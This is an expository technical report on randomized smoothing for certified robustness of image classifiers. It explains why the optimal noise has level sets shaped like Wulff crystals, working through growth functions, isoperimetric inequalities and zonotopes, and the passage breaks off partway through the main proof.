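# Wulff crystals and the choice of noise shape in randomized smoothing

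## How randomized smoothing works and what the noise has to do

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose answer provably stays the same when someone changes the input a little. It takes an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, runs it on many copies of the input with fresh random noise added to each, and returns the most common label. The size of the change it can guarantee against depends on the probability distribution of the noise and on how one measures the change. Gaussian noise has been the usual choice. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved that, under some important conditions, the best noise for a given measure of change has a density whose contours are shaped like a Wulff crystal, a form that physicists have studied since 1901.

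### From fooled classifiers to certificates

Randomized smoothing addresses a weakness of image classifiers. An adversary can usually take a picture that a neural network labels correctly and change its predicted class with an alteration too small for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) described this problem, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still starts from the sensitivity of modern classifiers to small perturbations. Researchers have proposed many heuristic defences, but stronger attacks later broke most of them.

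A certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no perturbation below a stated size changes the network's answer. It offers more than a defence that has only survived the attacks people tried. One way to find such a proof is to reason about the network's weights and layers, but this quickly gets hard as networks grow. According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 nobody had made exact methods of this kind work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it only requires running the network and counting the labels it outputs.

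### The vote, the perturbation and the noise

Write an image x as a list of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. For CIFAR-10, a standard data set of small colour photographs, d is 3,072. The *base classifier* f is the ordinary network. The *smoothed classifier* g adds noise δ, drawn from a distribution q, and returns the winner of the vote:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + δ) = c is largest.

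The rest of the analysis depends on ρ (rho), the probability that the base classifier returns the correct class on a noisy copy of the input. If ρ exceeds 1/2, the smoothed classifier is right. With more than two classes, the correct one could win with less than half the vote, and some papers state their guarantees in terms of the winner and the runner-up. Yang and colleagues point out that, in practice, implementations group all the wrong classes together and check only whether the correct one keeps its majority.

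The adversary adds a vector v to the image, and a norm measures the size of v. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the coordinates, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The perturbations of size at most 1 form the *adversary's ball* B. In two dimensions the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L-infinity ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. An L1 adversary limited to size r can change one coordinate of an image by r or spread the same total change over many. An L-infinity adversary with the same limit can change every coordinate by r at once, which gives a perturbation of Euclidean length √d times r, or about 55r for a CIFAR-10 image. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness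 levels out of 255, a hundred pixels by 25 levels, or a thousand by 8.

The *certified radius* is a perturbation size, in a stated norm, below which the smoothed prediction provably cannot change.

This report also refers often to three kinds of noise. Gaussian noise has a bell-shaped density whose contours are circles in two dimensions and spheres in more. Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖₁/λ), where ‖x‖₁ is the L1 norm and λ sets the width. This density has a sharp peak at the centre, and its contours are diamonds in two dimensions and octahedra in three. Uniform noise on a cube has constant density inside the cube and none outside. The three are usually compared at the same noise level σ (sigma), the root mean square size of the noise per coordinate. A cube that matches a Gaussian of level σ extends √3·σ from its centre along each axis.

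The noise is large compared with the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) has a typical L2 length near 97. Cohen and colleagues used this noise to certify robustness to perturbations of length around 0.5. They suggest the method can be read as drowning out a small malicious change with a large random one.

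### Estimating ρ, and the price of wide noise

Nobody can compute ρ exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appears. From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on ρ, which replaces ρ in every formula. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the resulting certificate is wrong. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a data set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, took them 110 seconds. Zargarbashi and colleagues use only 50 runs to pick the label and 1,950 to certify it, and still consider this too much computation for many uses.

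Sampling also limits how high the lower bound can go. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is only 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993.

Wide noise makes the vote more stable, because a shift of a given length moves a wide cloud by a smaller fraction of its width, but it also obscures the image. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly, and for 49% of images it was both correct and certified against every L2 perturbation shorter than 0.5. With σ = 1.00, accuracy on unperturbed images dropped to 44%, though 12% of images now had certificates out to length 3.0. Under arbitrarily wide noise, the smoothed classifier returns roughly the same answer for every input, which makes it extremely robust but useless.

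The base classifier also has to handle the noise. A network trained only on clean photographs can't be expected to label noisy ones correctly, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when training leaves out the noise. The standard remedy is to train on noisy images. Some recent systems instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier; *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, as the denoiser. The certificate is valid for any base classifier, but these methods affect how large ρ is and therefore how much can be certified.

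### Why the certificate has to assume the worst region

Suppose we have measured ρ at x and want to know whether a perturbation v would change the vote. Let U be the set of noise values δ for which the base classifier's output f(x + δ) is a wrong class, so U has probability 1 − ρ under the noise. Moving the input by v has the same effect as keeping U fixed and moving the noise distribution by v. The probability of a wrong label therefore becomes q(U − v), where U − v is U shifted by −v.

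If one knew U, one could simply compute this. But U is the error region of a large neural network in thousands of dimensions, and all the sampling has revealed about it is a single number, its probability. The same number fits a region scattered evenly around x and a region massed exactly on the side towards which the adversary is about to move. So one has to ask how bad it could get, and the *growth function* records the answer:

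G_q(p, v) = the largest value of q(U − v) over all regions U with q(U) = p.

G_q(p, v) is the largest probability that a region of probability p can have after the noise shifts by v. The smoothed prediction is safe for every perturbation in an allowed set if the supremum of G_q(1 − ρ, v) over all v in that set is below 1/2. The largest multiple of the adversary's ball B for which this holds gives the best radius that can be certified from ρ.

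The worst region has probability p before the shift and the largest possible probability after it. A small patch of space near a point z has probability q(z) before the shift and q(z − v) after it. We can find the worst region by adding patches in decreasing order of the ratio q(z − v)/q(z) until their total probability before the shift reaches p. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) sets this up as a fractional knapsack problem. Statisticians know the result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from a 1933 paper on hypothesis tests.

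For Gaussian noise the ratio rises steadily in the direction of v, so the worst region is everything beyond a flat plane perpendicular to v. Write N for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The growth function is then N(N⁻¹(p) + ‖v‖₂/σ), and it stays below 1/2 as long as

‖v‖₂ < σ·N⁻¹(ρ).

A vote of ρ = 0.9 certifies an L2 radius of 1.28σ, and ρ = 0.99 certifies 2.33σ. The sampling ceiling of ρ = 0.99993 limits the radius to about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, that limit is about 0.95, so certifying a radius of 3.0 requires wider noise no matter how good the network is.

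Given only ρ, no larger radius can be guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than this radius, there is a base classifier with exactly the observed vote whose smoothed answer changes. Earlier guarantees were looser. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Lecuyer and colleagues first borrowed bounds from differential privacy (the study of how little a noisy output can reveal about any one input), Li and colleagues improved on them with a measure of distance between distributions, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the tight bound.

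Learning more about the base classifier than ρ can improve the certificate. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes probing the classifier with several noises of different widths while using a single noise for the vote. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that gathers much fuller information but takes about 100 times as much computation as certifying from ρ alone. Their own results, including those on Wulff crystals, assume that only ρ is known, so the certification problem depends only on the noise q, the ball B and ρ.

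### Uniform noise: counting the exposed volume

For most distributions the worst region has an awkward shape. For uniform noise it is easy to describe, and this case already contains most of the geometry. Let the noise be uniform on a set S of volume 1, so that the probability of a region equals the volume of its overlap with S. Shift the noise by v, and the cloud now fills S + v. Space falls into three useful parts:

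- The overlap of S and S + v has density 1 before and after the shift. A region gains and loses nothing there.
- The part of S that the cloud leaves behind has density 1 before and 0 after. A region loses everything it has there.
- The part of S + v outside S has density 0 before and 1 after. It costs nothing, and every bit of it is gain.

The worst region therefore takes all the free space outside S and puts its budget p in the overlap, where it keeps its value. This gives the formula of Yang and colleagues,

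G_q(p, v) = min(1, p + Vol((S + v) \ S)),

where (S + v) \ S is the part of the shifted set that sticks out of the original. The shape of the noise enters only through this *exposed volume*.

If S is a unit square, a shift of r along one axis exposes a strip of area r. A shift of (r, r) along the diagonal leaves an overlap of (1 − r)², so it exposes an area of 1 − (1 − r)² = 2r − r². For r = 0.1, the areas are 0.10 and 0.19.

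Suppose ρ = 0.8. The error region has probability 0.2, so the exposed area must stay under 0.3. An L1 adversary exposes the most area by moving along an axis, since splitting the same budget between the two coordinates exposes slightly less. The certified L1 radius is therefore 0.3. An L-infinity adversary exposes the most area by moving along the diagonal, where the exposed area is 2r − r². This reaches 0.3 at r ≈ 0.163, which is the certified L-infinity radius. The noise and the vote are the same in both cases, but the L1 radius is nearly twice as large because an L-infinity adversary can shift the square by the full radius in both coordinates at once.

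For small shifts there is a neat general rule. Cut S into thin needles parallel to v. If S is convex, each line in that direction meets it in a single segment, and sliding the segment forward by r·v exposes a piece of length r·‖v‖₂ at its front end. The total amount of needle, measured across the direction of travel, is the area of the shadow that S casts along v. So the exposed volume grows at the rate

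‖v‖₂ · Vol(Π_v S),

where Π_v S is the projection of S along the direction of v, a set of one dimension less. For the unit square and v = (1, 0), the length is 1 and the shadow is 1 wide, so the rate is 1. For v = (1, 1) the length is √2 and the shadow is the full diagonal, also √2, so the rate is 2. The −r² in the exact area comes from the short needles near two of the corners, which move clear of the square before they have exposed a full r·‖v‖₂.

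If S is not convex, a line can enter and leave it several times and expose something at each exit, so the total has to be summed over the whole surface. Each patch that faces at least partly forwards contributes its area times the component of v along its outward normal, and the other patches contribute nothing.

### The growth rate Φ and the integral certificate

Noise such as the Gaussian has no edge to expose, but the idea of a rate carries over. Yang and colleagues define the *growth rate* Φ(p) as the fastest rate at which a region of probability p can gain probability when the input starts to move, over all regions and over all directions v with norm 1:

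Φ(p) is the supremum, over all vectors v with ‖v‖ = 1 and all sets U with q(U) = p, of the limit of (q(U − rv) − p)/r as r → 0.

Φ is defined using the adversary's norm, so it depends on both the noise and B, and the same noise has different values of Φ against an L1 and an L-infinity adversary. For uniform noise on a convex set S of volume 1, Φ is the largest value of ‖v‖₂·Vol(Π_v S) over v in B, and it is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

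A noise density q with a gradient can be written as proportional to exp(−ψ), so that ψ rises where the density falls. When the noise starts to shift along v, the probability near a point z changes at the relative rate ⟨v, ∇ψ(z)⟩, which is how steeply the log-density falls in that direction. The worst region consists of the points where this rate is highest, added until their total probability reaches p. For any fixed region, the rate at which its probability grows is linear in v, so the maximum over the set B of allowed shifts is always attained at a corner, and only the corners need checking. The L1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, and symmetry usually reduces the check to one.

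For Gaussian noise and an L2 adversary, ∇ψ(z) is z/σ², and its component along any unit vector is a one-dimensional Gaussian. The worst region is again a half-space, and Φ(p) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off a tail of probability p, divided by σ. This is 0.40/σ at p = 1/2 but 0.027/σ at p = 0.01, so a small error region grows slowly at first, then faster as it approaches half the vote.

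To get from a rate to a radius, follow the vote along a straight path. Move the input from x in some direction at unit speed, as the adversary's norm measures speed, and let p(t) be the probability of a wrong label after distance t. At the start p(0) = 1 − ρ. At every later point the error region, seen from where the input now stands, is some region of probability p(t), and no such region can grow faster than Φ allows. So dp/dt ≤ Φ(p). Climbing from p to p + dp then takes a distance of at least dp/Φ(p), and climbing all the way to a tie takes at least

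R = ∫ dp/Φ(p), integrated from p = 1 − ρ to p = 1/2.

No perturbation smaller than R can change the outcome of the vote. Yang and colleagues call this the *differential method*. It generalises a proof by Salman and colleagues for the Gaussian case. Substituting the Gaussian Φ into the integral recovers σ·N⁻¹(ρ).

In general, R is a lower bound on the radius that the growth function would certify, because the argument allows a new worst-case region at every step, while a real base classifier has one error region that stays fixed as the input moves. For the unit square with ρ = 0.8, Φ is 1 against the L1 adversary and the integral gives R = 0.3, exactly the radius found above. Against the L-infinity adversary, Φ is 2 and R = 0.15, slightly below the true 0.163. Yang and colleagues compared the two calculations for a noise with spherical contours against an L2 adversary. They found the integral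 very slightly loose in 2 and 4 dimensions, and they could not tell the curves apart in 32 and 1,024 dimensions.

The density of uniform noise on the square jumps at the edge, so it has no gradient there and the basic form of the theorem does not cover it. Yang and colleagues extend the method to densities with jumps by adding a term for the probability that a region can gain across the jump. For uniform noise, this term is again the exposed volume.

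### Which noise makes Φ smallest?

A smaller Φ means a larger radius from the same vote. Stretching the noise always shrinks Φ, since doubling the width in every direction halves it, but this makes the base classifier less accurate. The question is therefore which shape is best at a fixed size. For uniform noise, this means finding the set S of volume 1 with the smallest worst-case exposure to moves in B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, rightly remarks that different noises correspond to different norms and to different isoperimetric problems, which ask for the least surface that can enclose a given volume.

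Yang and colleagues expect a reader to guess one of two answers, and each has something going for it.

The first guess for the noise shape is the ball B itself, which gives a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖/λ), where ‖x‖ is the adversary's own norm. By the triangle inequality, a shift by v changes ‖x‖ by at most ‖v‖, so the density changes by at most a factor of exp(‖v‖/λ) at any point. Differential privacy relies on bounds of this kind, and Lecuyer and colleagues drew on that literature when they used Laplace noise, which has L1-shaped contours, against an L1 adversary. Geometry also supports this guess. A body that stretches towards the corners of B, where the adversary can move furthest, tends to have a narrow shadow when viewed from those directions, which leaves it little exposed to shifts along them.

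The second guess is the *dual* of B, the set of points x with ⟨x, v⟩ ≤ 1 for every v in B. The L1 and L-infinity balls are duals of each other, and the L2 ball is its own dual. One argument for the dual is that when an L1 adversary moves a cube along one axis, only the front face moves into new space, because the other faces are either parallel to the motion or at the back. A diamond or an octahedron has no face parallel to an axis, so half of its surface moves into new space.

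In two dimensions the projection formula settles the contest quickly. These are the growth rates for uniform noise on three shapes of area 1:

| Adversary's ball | Noise on a square | Noise on a disc | Noise on a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (diamond) | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| L2 (disc) | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| L-infinity (square) | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.41 |

The dual has the lowest rate in every row, but it is not always the best shape in three dimensions. Against an L-infinity adversary, whose ball is a cube, uniform noise on a cube of volume 1 has a growth rate of 3.00. The dual shape, an octahedron, has a rate of 2.48 at the same volume. A round ball of that volume has a lower rate, 2.09, but even that is not the minimum. The Wulff crystal of B minimises the rate for this adversary and for any other whose ball is symmetric enough.

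## The Wulff crystal, the shape of least surface energy

The Wulff crystal comes from crystallography, where it describes the shape a crystal takes at equilibrium. Forming a surface takes energy, because atoms there lack some of the neighbours they would bond with inside the material. In the 1870s the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs proposed that a droplet or crystal of fixed volume settles into the shape with the least total surface energy. In a liquid, the energy per unit area is the same everywhere on the surface, so this shape is a sphere. A crystal's surface energy per unit area depends on which way the surface faces, because cutting in some directions breaks more bonds, or stronger ones, than cutting in others.

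A flat toy crystal makes this concrete. Put atoms on a square grid with unit spacing, bond each one to its four nearest neighbours, and let the horizontal bonds be twice as strong as the vertical ones. Consider a straight cut whose perpendicular is the unit vector n = (n₁, n₂). Per unit of length, the cut severs |n₁| horizontal bonds and |n₂| vertical ones on average, so it costs

γ(n) = 2|n₁| + |n₂|.

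A vertical edge therefore has surface energy 2 per unit length, and a horizontal edge has 1. A rectangle of width w and height h has surface energy 2w + 4h. Among rectangles of area 8, the minimum is 16, at w = 4 and h = 2. A square of the same area has surface energy 17.0, and a disc has 19.1. The best rectangle has short vertical edges because their energy per unit length is higher, and this shape puts them twice as far from the centre as the horizontal edges.

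In any number of dimensions, the *surface energy* of a body S is the integral of the cost over its surface,

E(S) = ∫ γ(n(x)) dA, taken over the boundary of S,

where n(x) is the outward unit normal at the surface point x. The problem is to minimise E(S) at fixed volume.

### Wulff's construction

In 1901 the Russian crystallographer Georg Wulff published a recipe for the answer. For each direction n, go out from a central point to the distance γ(n), put a plane there at right angles to n, and throw away everything beyond it. What remains after every cut is the *Wulff crystal*

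W = {x : ⟨x, n⟩ ≤ γ(n) for every direction n}.

For the toy crystal, the cuts in the horizontal directions lie at distance 2 and the vertical ones at distance 1. These four cuts leave the rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. The remaining cuts remove nothing more. The diagonal cut, for instance, lies at distance 3/√2 and touches the corner (2, 1).

So far γ applies only to unit vectors, but we can extend it to vectors of any length by setting γ(tn) = t·γ(n) for positive t. If the extended γ is a norm, dividing both sides of ⟨x, n⟩ ≤ γ(n) by γ(n) turns the condition into ⟨x, v⟩ ≤ 1 for every v in the unit ball of γ. W is therefore the dual of that ball, and the norm with unit ball W is the *dual norm* of γ.

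If the surface energy per unit area is the same in every direction, γ is the Euclidean norm and W is a ball, like a soap bubble. If γ is the L1 norm, W is a cube. If γ is the L-infinity norm, W is a cross-polytope (the L1 ball, an octahedron in three dimensions).

Whether W has flat faces also depends on γ. Alessio Figalli's review *Quantitative isoperimetric inequalities* calls a cost *crystalline* if it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. W is then a polyhedron. The toy cost is the maximum of the four functions ±2n₁ ± n₂, one for each corner of the rectangle. Costs that vary smoothly and curve enough in every direction give crystals with smooth, rounded surfaces. Such costs are used to model liquid drops.

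### The isoperimetric theorem and a proof

Wulff's recipe does give the minimum. For any body S in d dimensions,

E(S) ≥ d · Vol(W)^(1/d) · Vol(S)^((d−1)/d),

and S = W attains equality. John Brothers and Frank Morgan proved the version that Yang and colleagues rely on in 1994. It covers every measurable set of finite perimeter, which roughly means any set, however irregular, whose surface area makes sense and is finite. It also includes a uniqueness clause: a set with the volume of W has the energy of W only if it is a shifted copy of W, up to a set of volume zero.

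For well-behaved bodies the inequality follows quickly from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a basic result about adding sets. The sum X + Y of two sets consists of all points x + y with x in X and y in Y. Brunn–Minkowski bounds its volume from below:

Vol(X + Y)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(X)^(1/d) + Vol(Y)^(1/d).

For boxes with parallel sides, the inequality follows from the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. If the boxes have sides aᵢ and bᵢ, their sum has sides aᵢ + bᵢ. Dividing the inequality by its left-hand side turns the two terms on the right into the geometric means of the fractions aᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ) and bᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ). These are no larger than the corresponding arithmetic means, which add up to 1. Hadwiger and Ohmann derived the general inequality from this fact about means, and Harutyunyan (2016), in *Quantitative anisotropic isoperimetric and Brunn-Minkowski inequalities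 for convex sets*, notes that their derivation takes about a page.

Now add a small copy εW of the crystal to the body S. Near a surface point with normal n, this pushes the surface outward by the furthest that εW reaches in the direction n. Since γ is a norm, that distance is exactly ε·γ(n). The added layer has volume ε·∫γ(n) dA, plus terms that shrink faster than ε. Surface energy is therefore a derivative:

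E(S) = the derivative of Vol(S + εW) with respect to ε, at ε = 0.

Brunn–Minkowski bounds the growth of this volume from below. Raising it to the power d gives

Vol(S + εW) ≥ (Vol(S)^(1/d) + ε·Vol(W)^(1/d))^d.

The two sides are equal at ε = 0, so the left side must initially grow at least as fast as the right. The derivative of the right side at ε = 0 is d·Vol(W)^(1/d)·Vol(S)^((d−1)/d), which proves the inequality. If S = W, then W + εW = (1 + ε)W because W is convex. The volume of this set is (1 + ε)^d·Vol(W), and its derivative at ε = 0 is d·Vol(W), which equals the bound.

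The toy crystal, the 4-by-2 rectangle, can serve as a check. Let S be the square of area 8, with side √8. Adding ε times the crystal to S gives a rectangle with sides √8 + 4ε and √8 + 2ε. Its area grows at the initial rate 6√8 ≈ 17.0, which is the energy computed above for the square. The lower bound is 2·√8·√8 = 16, which is the energy of the crystal.

### Uniqueness, and who proved what

A second proof, due to Mikhael Gromov, also shows why the minimiser is unique. Figalli presents a version that uses *optimal transport*, the study of efficient ways to move mass from one place to another. Take a map T that carries S onto W and changes all volumes by the same factor, Vol(W)/Vol(S). A theorem of Yann Brenier guarantees such a map that is also the gradient of a convex function, so that at each point the matrix of its derivatives has positive eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. Then:

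1. The product of the eigenvalues is Vol(W)/Vol(S), and their sum is the divergence of T. Since the arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean, the divergence is at least d·(Vol(W)/Vol(S))^(1/d) everywhere.
2. Integrating over S gives at least d·Vol(W)^(1/d)·Vol(S)^((d−1)/d), the right-hand side of the theorem.
3. By the divergence theorem, the same integral equals the integral of ⟨T(x), n(x)⟩ over the surface of S. Each T(x) lies in W, so ⟨T(x), n(x)⟩ ≤ γ(n(x)), and the integral is at most E(S).

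Suppose S has the same volume and energy as W. Then the two means in step 1 must agree at every point, so all the eigenvalues are equal. Since their product is 1, each is 1. The map T therefore only shifts points, and S is a shifted copy of W.

This argument needs a smooth, connected S. The inequality extends to rough sets by approximating them with smooth ones, but this approximation does not prove uniqueness, because each smooth set could have strictly more energy than the crystal while the excess shrinks to zero in the limit. *Wulff Shape Isoperimetric* (Morgan, 2021) includes letters from 1994 in which Morgan calls uniqueness for nonsmooth sets the main accomplishment of his paper with Brothers.

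Wulff gave no proof. According to *Sharp isoperimetric inequalities via the ABP method* (2013), Dinghas used Brunn–Minkowski to treat convex polyhedra, and Jean Taylor later proved the theorem for sets of finite perimeter. Dinghas's paper dates from 1944 and Taylor's work from the 1970s. Irene Fonseca and Stefan Müller published a uniqueness proof in 1991, three years before Brothers and Morgan. The inequality for general norms may be older than Wulff's work, since Gromov attributed it to work Hermann Brunn did in the 1880s. Morgan obtained Brunn's 1887 thesis, found nothing in it about general norms, and wrote to Gromov for a reference but received no reply.

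### How closely a near-minimal energy fixes the shape

Uniqueness alone does not imply that a body with almost the least energy looks almost like the crystal. To study whether it does, we need to measure both the excess energy and the difference in shape. The *deficit* δ(S) is the relative excess energy, so δ(S) = 0.01 means that S has 1% more energy than a crystal of the same volume. To compute the *asymmetry* A(S), we scale the crystal to the volume of S and shift it to overlap S as much as possible. We then add the volume of S outside the crystal to the volume of the crystal outside S, and divide the sum by the volume of S. The asymmetry is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for no overlap.

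Esposito, Fusco and Trombetti (2005), in *A quantitative version of the isoperimetric inequality*, proved the first bound of this kind for general sets and general costs. It is weak: in three dimensions A is at most a constant times the sixth root of δ, and the root gets higher as the dimension grows. Figalli, Maggi and Pratelli (2010), in *A mass transportation approach to quantitative isoperimetric inequalities*, then found the right power by measuring how far Gromov's map T can be from a shift when the deficit is small. In every dimension,

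A(S) ≤ C(d)·√δ(S), with C(d) = 181·d⁷ / (2 − 2^((d−1)/d))^(3/2).

The square root is the best possible, because a small deformation of size t away from the minimum produces an energy deficit of order t².

Figalli and Maggi used this result to study small crystals under an outside force such as gravity. The smaller the crystal, the more its surface energy matters compared with that force. They proved that below some critical mass the equilibrium shape is connected and uniformly close to a Wulff crystal. In *A strong form of the quantitative Wulff inequality*, Neumayer (2015) showed that the deficit also limits how much the boundary of S can oscillate relative to the boundary of the crystal. A small deficit therefore rules out a finely wrinkled surface, even though the wrinkles would barely change the asymmetry.

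The constant C(d) is very large, however. It is about 52,000 in the plane and grows like 111·d^8.5 for large d. Since A is at most 2, the two-dimensional bound restricts the shape only if δ is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Harutyunyan obtained much smaller constants for convex bodies, which in the form above are 10·d³ in general and 10·d^2.5 for bodies symmetric about a centre. He conjectured that the true constant for convex bodies grows only in proportion to d. Even with his constant for symmetric bodies, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image the bound restricts the shape only if δ is below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

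A simple example shows that better proofs can't remove all of this dependence on dimension. Let the crystal be a cube of volume 1, and let S be a box of volume 1 with half its side lengths equal to e^t and the other half equal to e^(−t). The energy of S relative to the cube is the average of 1/side, which is cosh t, so the deficit δ is about t²/2. But S and the cube share a volume of only e^(−td/2). For small deformations the asymmetry is about td, or d·√(2δ), so the constant must grow at least in proportion to d. With d = 3,072 and t = 0.01, every side differs from 1 by about 1%. The box has only 0.005% more energy than the cube, but they share only about two ten-millionths of their volume.

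In high dimensions, then, a shape can have nearly the least surface energy without overlapping much with the crystal, which leaves more freedom in choosing a noise shape.

### The crystal with respect to an adversary's ball

Everything so far works for any norm γ. To connect the crystal with an adversary, Yang and colleagues choose a cost that depends on the adversary's ball B. Let v be a vertex of B picked uniformly at random, and write E for the average over this choice. The cost of a surface that faces n is

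‖n‖ = ½·E|⟨n, v⟩|.

This is the average rate at which a unit patch of surface facing n moves into new space when the body moves along a random vertex of B. The factor ½ arises because the vertices come in opposite pairs v and −v, and a patch counts only when it faces the direction of motion. The Wulff crystal for this surface energy is called the *crystal with respect to B*.

If B has m vertices, the Wulff crystal is the sum of m line segments, one from −v/(2m) to v/(2m) for each vertex v. The furthest such a segment reaches in the direction n is |⟨n, v⟩|/(2m). When we add sets, their reaches in any given direction also add, so the sum of the segments reaches 1/(2m) times the sum of |⟨n, v⟩| over all the vertices. This equals ‖n‖, the surface energy per unit area for normal n, which is also how far the crystal reaches in that direction. Only one closed convex body has a given reach in every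 direction, so the sum of the segments is the crystal.

A sum of line segments is called a *zonotope*. The zonotope of a set of vectors is usually defined as all sums of the vectors, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Its segments run from 0 to each vector v rather than being centred on 0, but this makes no difference here because the vertices of B add up to zero, so the shifts cancel. The crystal with respect to B is therefore the zonotope of B's vertices, shrunk by a factor of m.

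For the L1 ball the whole calculation is short. There are 2d vertices, the unit vectors along the axes and their negatives. The sum of |⟨n, v⟩| over them counts each |nᵢ| twice, so

‖n‖ = ½ · (1/2d) · 2‖n‖₁ = ‖n‖₁/(2d).

A point x belongs to the crystal if ⟨x, n⟩ ≤ ‖n‖₁/(2d) for every n. Taking n along the i-th axis, in either direction, shows that |xᵢ| ≤ 1/(2d). Conversely, if every coordinate satisfies this limit, then ⟨x, n⟩ ≤ Σ|xᵢ|·|nᵢ| ≤ ‖n‖₁/(2d) for every n. The crystal is therefore a cube with side 1/d. The zonotope is the same cube, because it is a sum of equal segments along the axes. The cube has 2d faces, each with area (1/d)^(d−1) and energy 1/(2d) per unit area, so its total surface energy is (1/d)^(d−1), which is d times its volume, as expected.

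For the L2 ball, every point of the sphere counts as a vertex. The average of |⟨n, v⟩| is then the same for all unit vectors n, and the crystal is a ball.

The L-infinity ball has 2^d vertices, the vectors whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. In two dimensions they form two opposite pairs, along the two diagonals of the square. The surface energy is ½·max(|n₁|, |n₂|), and the crystal is a square with its corners on the axes, at distance ½ from the centre. In three dimensions there are four pairs, along the four long diagonals of a cube. Any two of these diagonals span a pair of parallel faces of the crystal. There are six ways to choose two diagonals from four, so the crystal has twelve faces, all identical rhombuses, and is called a *rhombic dodecahedron*.

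The volume of a zonotope is the sum, over all choices of d of its vectors, of the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix they form. For the rhombic dodecahedron, merging each opposite pair of segments leaves four vectors, each a quarter of a vertex such as (1, 1, 1). Any three vertices from different pairs have a determinant of size 4, so any three of the scaled vectors have one of size 4/64. There are four ways to choose three, so the volume is ¼. In higher dimensions, Yang and colleagues know of no simpler description of the crystal than the zonotope itself.

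These shapes also describe physical crystals. Each |⟨n, v⟩| in the surface energy is proportional to the number of bonds along v that a cut with normal n would break. The cube is the equilibrium shape for a simple cubic lattice, where each atom bonds with its six neighbours along the axes. The rhombic dodecahedron is the equilibrium shape for a body-centred cubic lattice, where each atom bonds with eight neighbours at the corners of a cube around it.

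The phrase "the Wulff crystal of a norm" is ambiguous, because the norm may be the one that defines the surface energy or the one that measures the adversary's perturbations. Yang and colleagues use the phrase in the adversary sense in their abstract, but in the surface-energy sense in their statement of the isoperimetric theorem. Both readings give a cube for L1 and a ball for L2. For L-infinity they give the same shape in two dimensions, apart from size, but in three dimensions the surface-energy reading gives an octahedron and the adversary reading gives a rhombic dodecahedron. Using the adversary's norm to define the surface energy always produces the dual of B. The original paper's main definition also omits the factor ½, so its crystal is twice as large but has the same shape.

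## Why the best noise has Wulff-crystal level sets

An adversary picks the worst direction in B, while the crystal's surface energy is an average over the vertices of B. Yang and colleagues proved that when the ball B is sufficiently symmetric, the body with the least surface energy is also the one least exposed to the worst attack. Their first theorem covers uniform noise, where the only choice is the region S that the noise fills. Their second covers noise whose density varies, and its proof treats each superlevel set (the region where the density is at least a given value) as a separate body.

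### The theorem for uniform noise

Let B be a polytope that is symmetric about the origin and not flat in any direction. Suppose also that for any two of its vertices, some linear map permutes the vertices and carries the one to the other. Then among all sets S with a given volume and a finite perimeter, the Wulff crystal with respect to B minimises the growth rate

Φ = the maximum, over v in B, of the limit of Vol((S + rv) \ S)/r as r → 0.

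S need not be convex or even connected, but it must have finite perimeter, because otherwise the limit does not exist. The proof has five steps.

1. Write the rate as an integral over the surface of S. Only the patches that face forwards expose new space, so the exposed volume grows at the rate F(v) = ∫ max(0, ⟨n, v⟩) dA, where n is the outward unit normal.
2. Reduce the attacks to vertices. For a fixed n, max(0, ⟨n, v⟩) is a convex function of v, so its integral F is convex too. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex, so Φ is the largest value of F over the vertices of B.
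3. Replace this maximum by the average of F over the vertices, which cannot be larger.
4. Move the average inside the integral. For a patch with normal n, the average of max(0, ⟨n, v⟩) is the cost ‖n‖ that defines the crystal with respect to B. Hence Φ is at least the surface energy of S, and by the isoperimetric theorem that energy is at least the energy of a crystal with the same volume.
5. Show that the crystal W attains the bound. W is a sum of segments along the vertices of B, so a linear map g that permutes the vertices only reorders the segments and maps W onto itself. It also carries the space that W exposes by moving along v to the space that W exposes by moving along gv. Some power of g returns every vertex to its place, so g cannot change volumes, and the two exposed volumes are equal. Maps of this kind connect any two vertices, so F has the same value at all of them, and its maximum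 equals its average.

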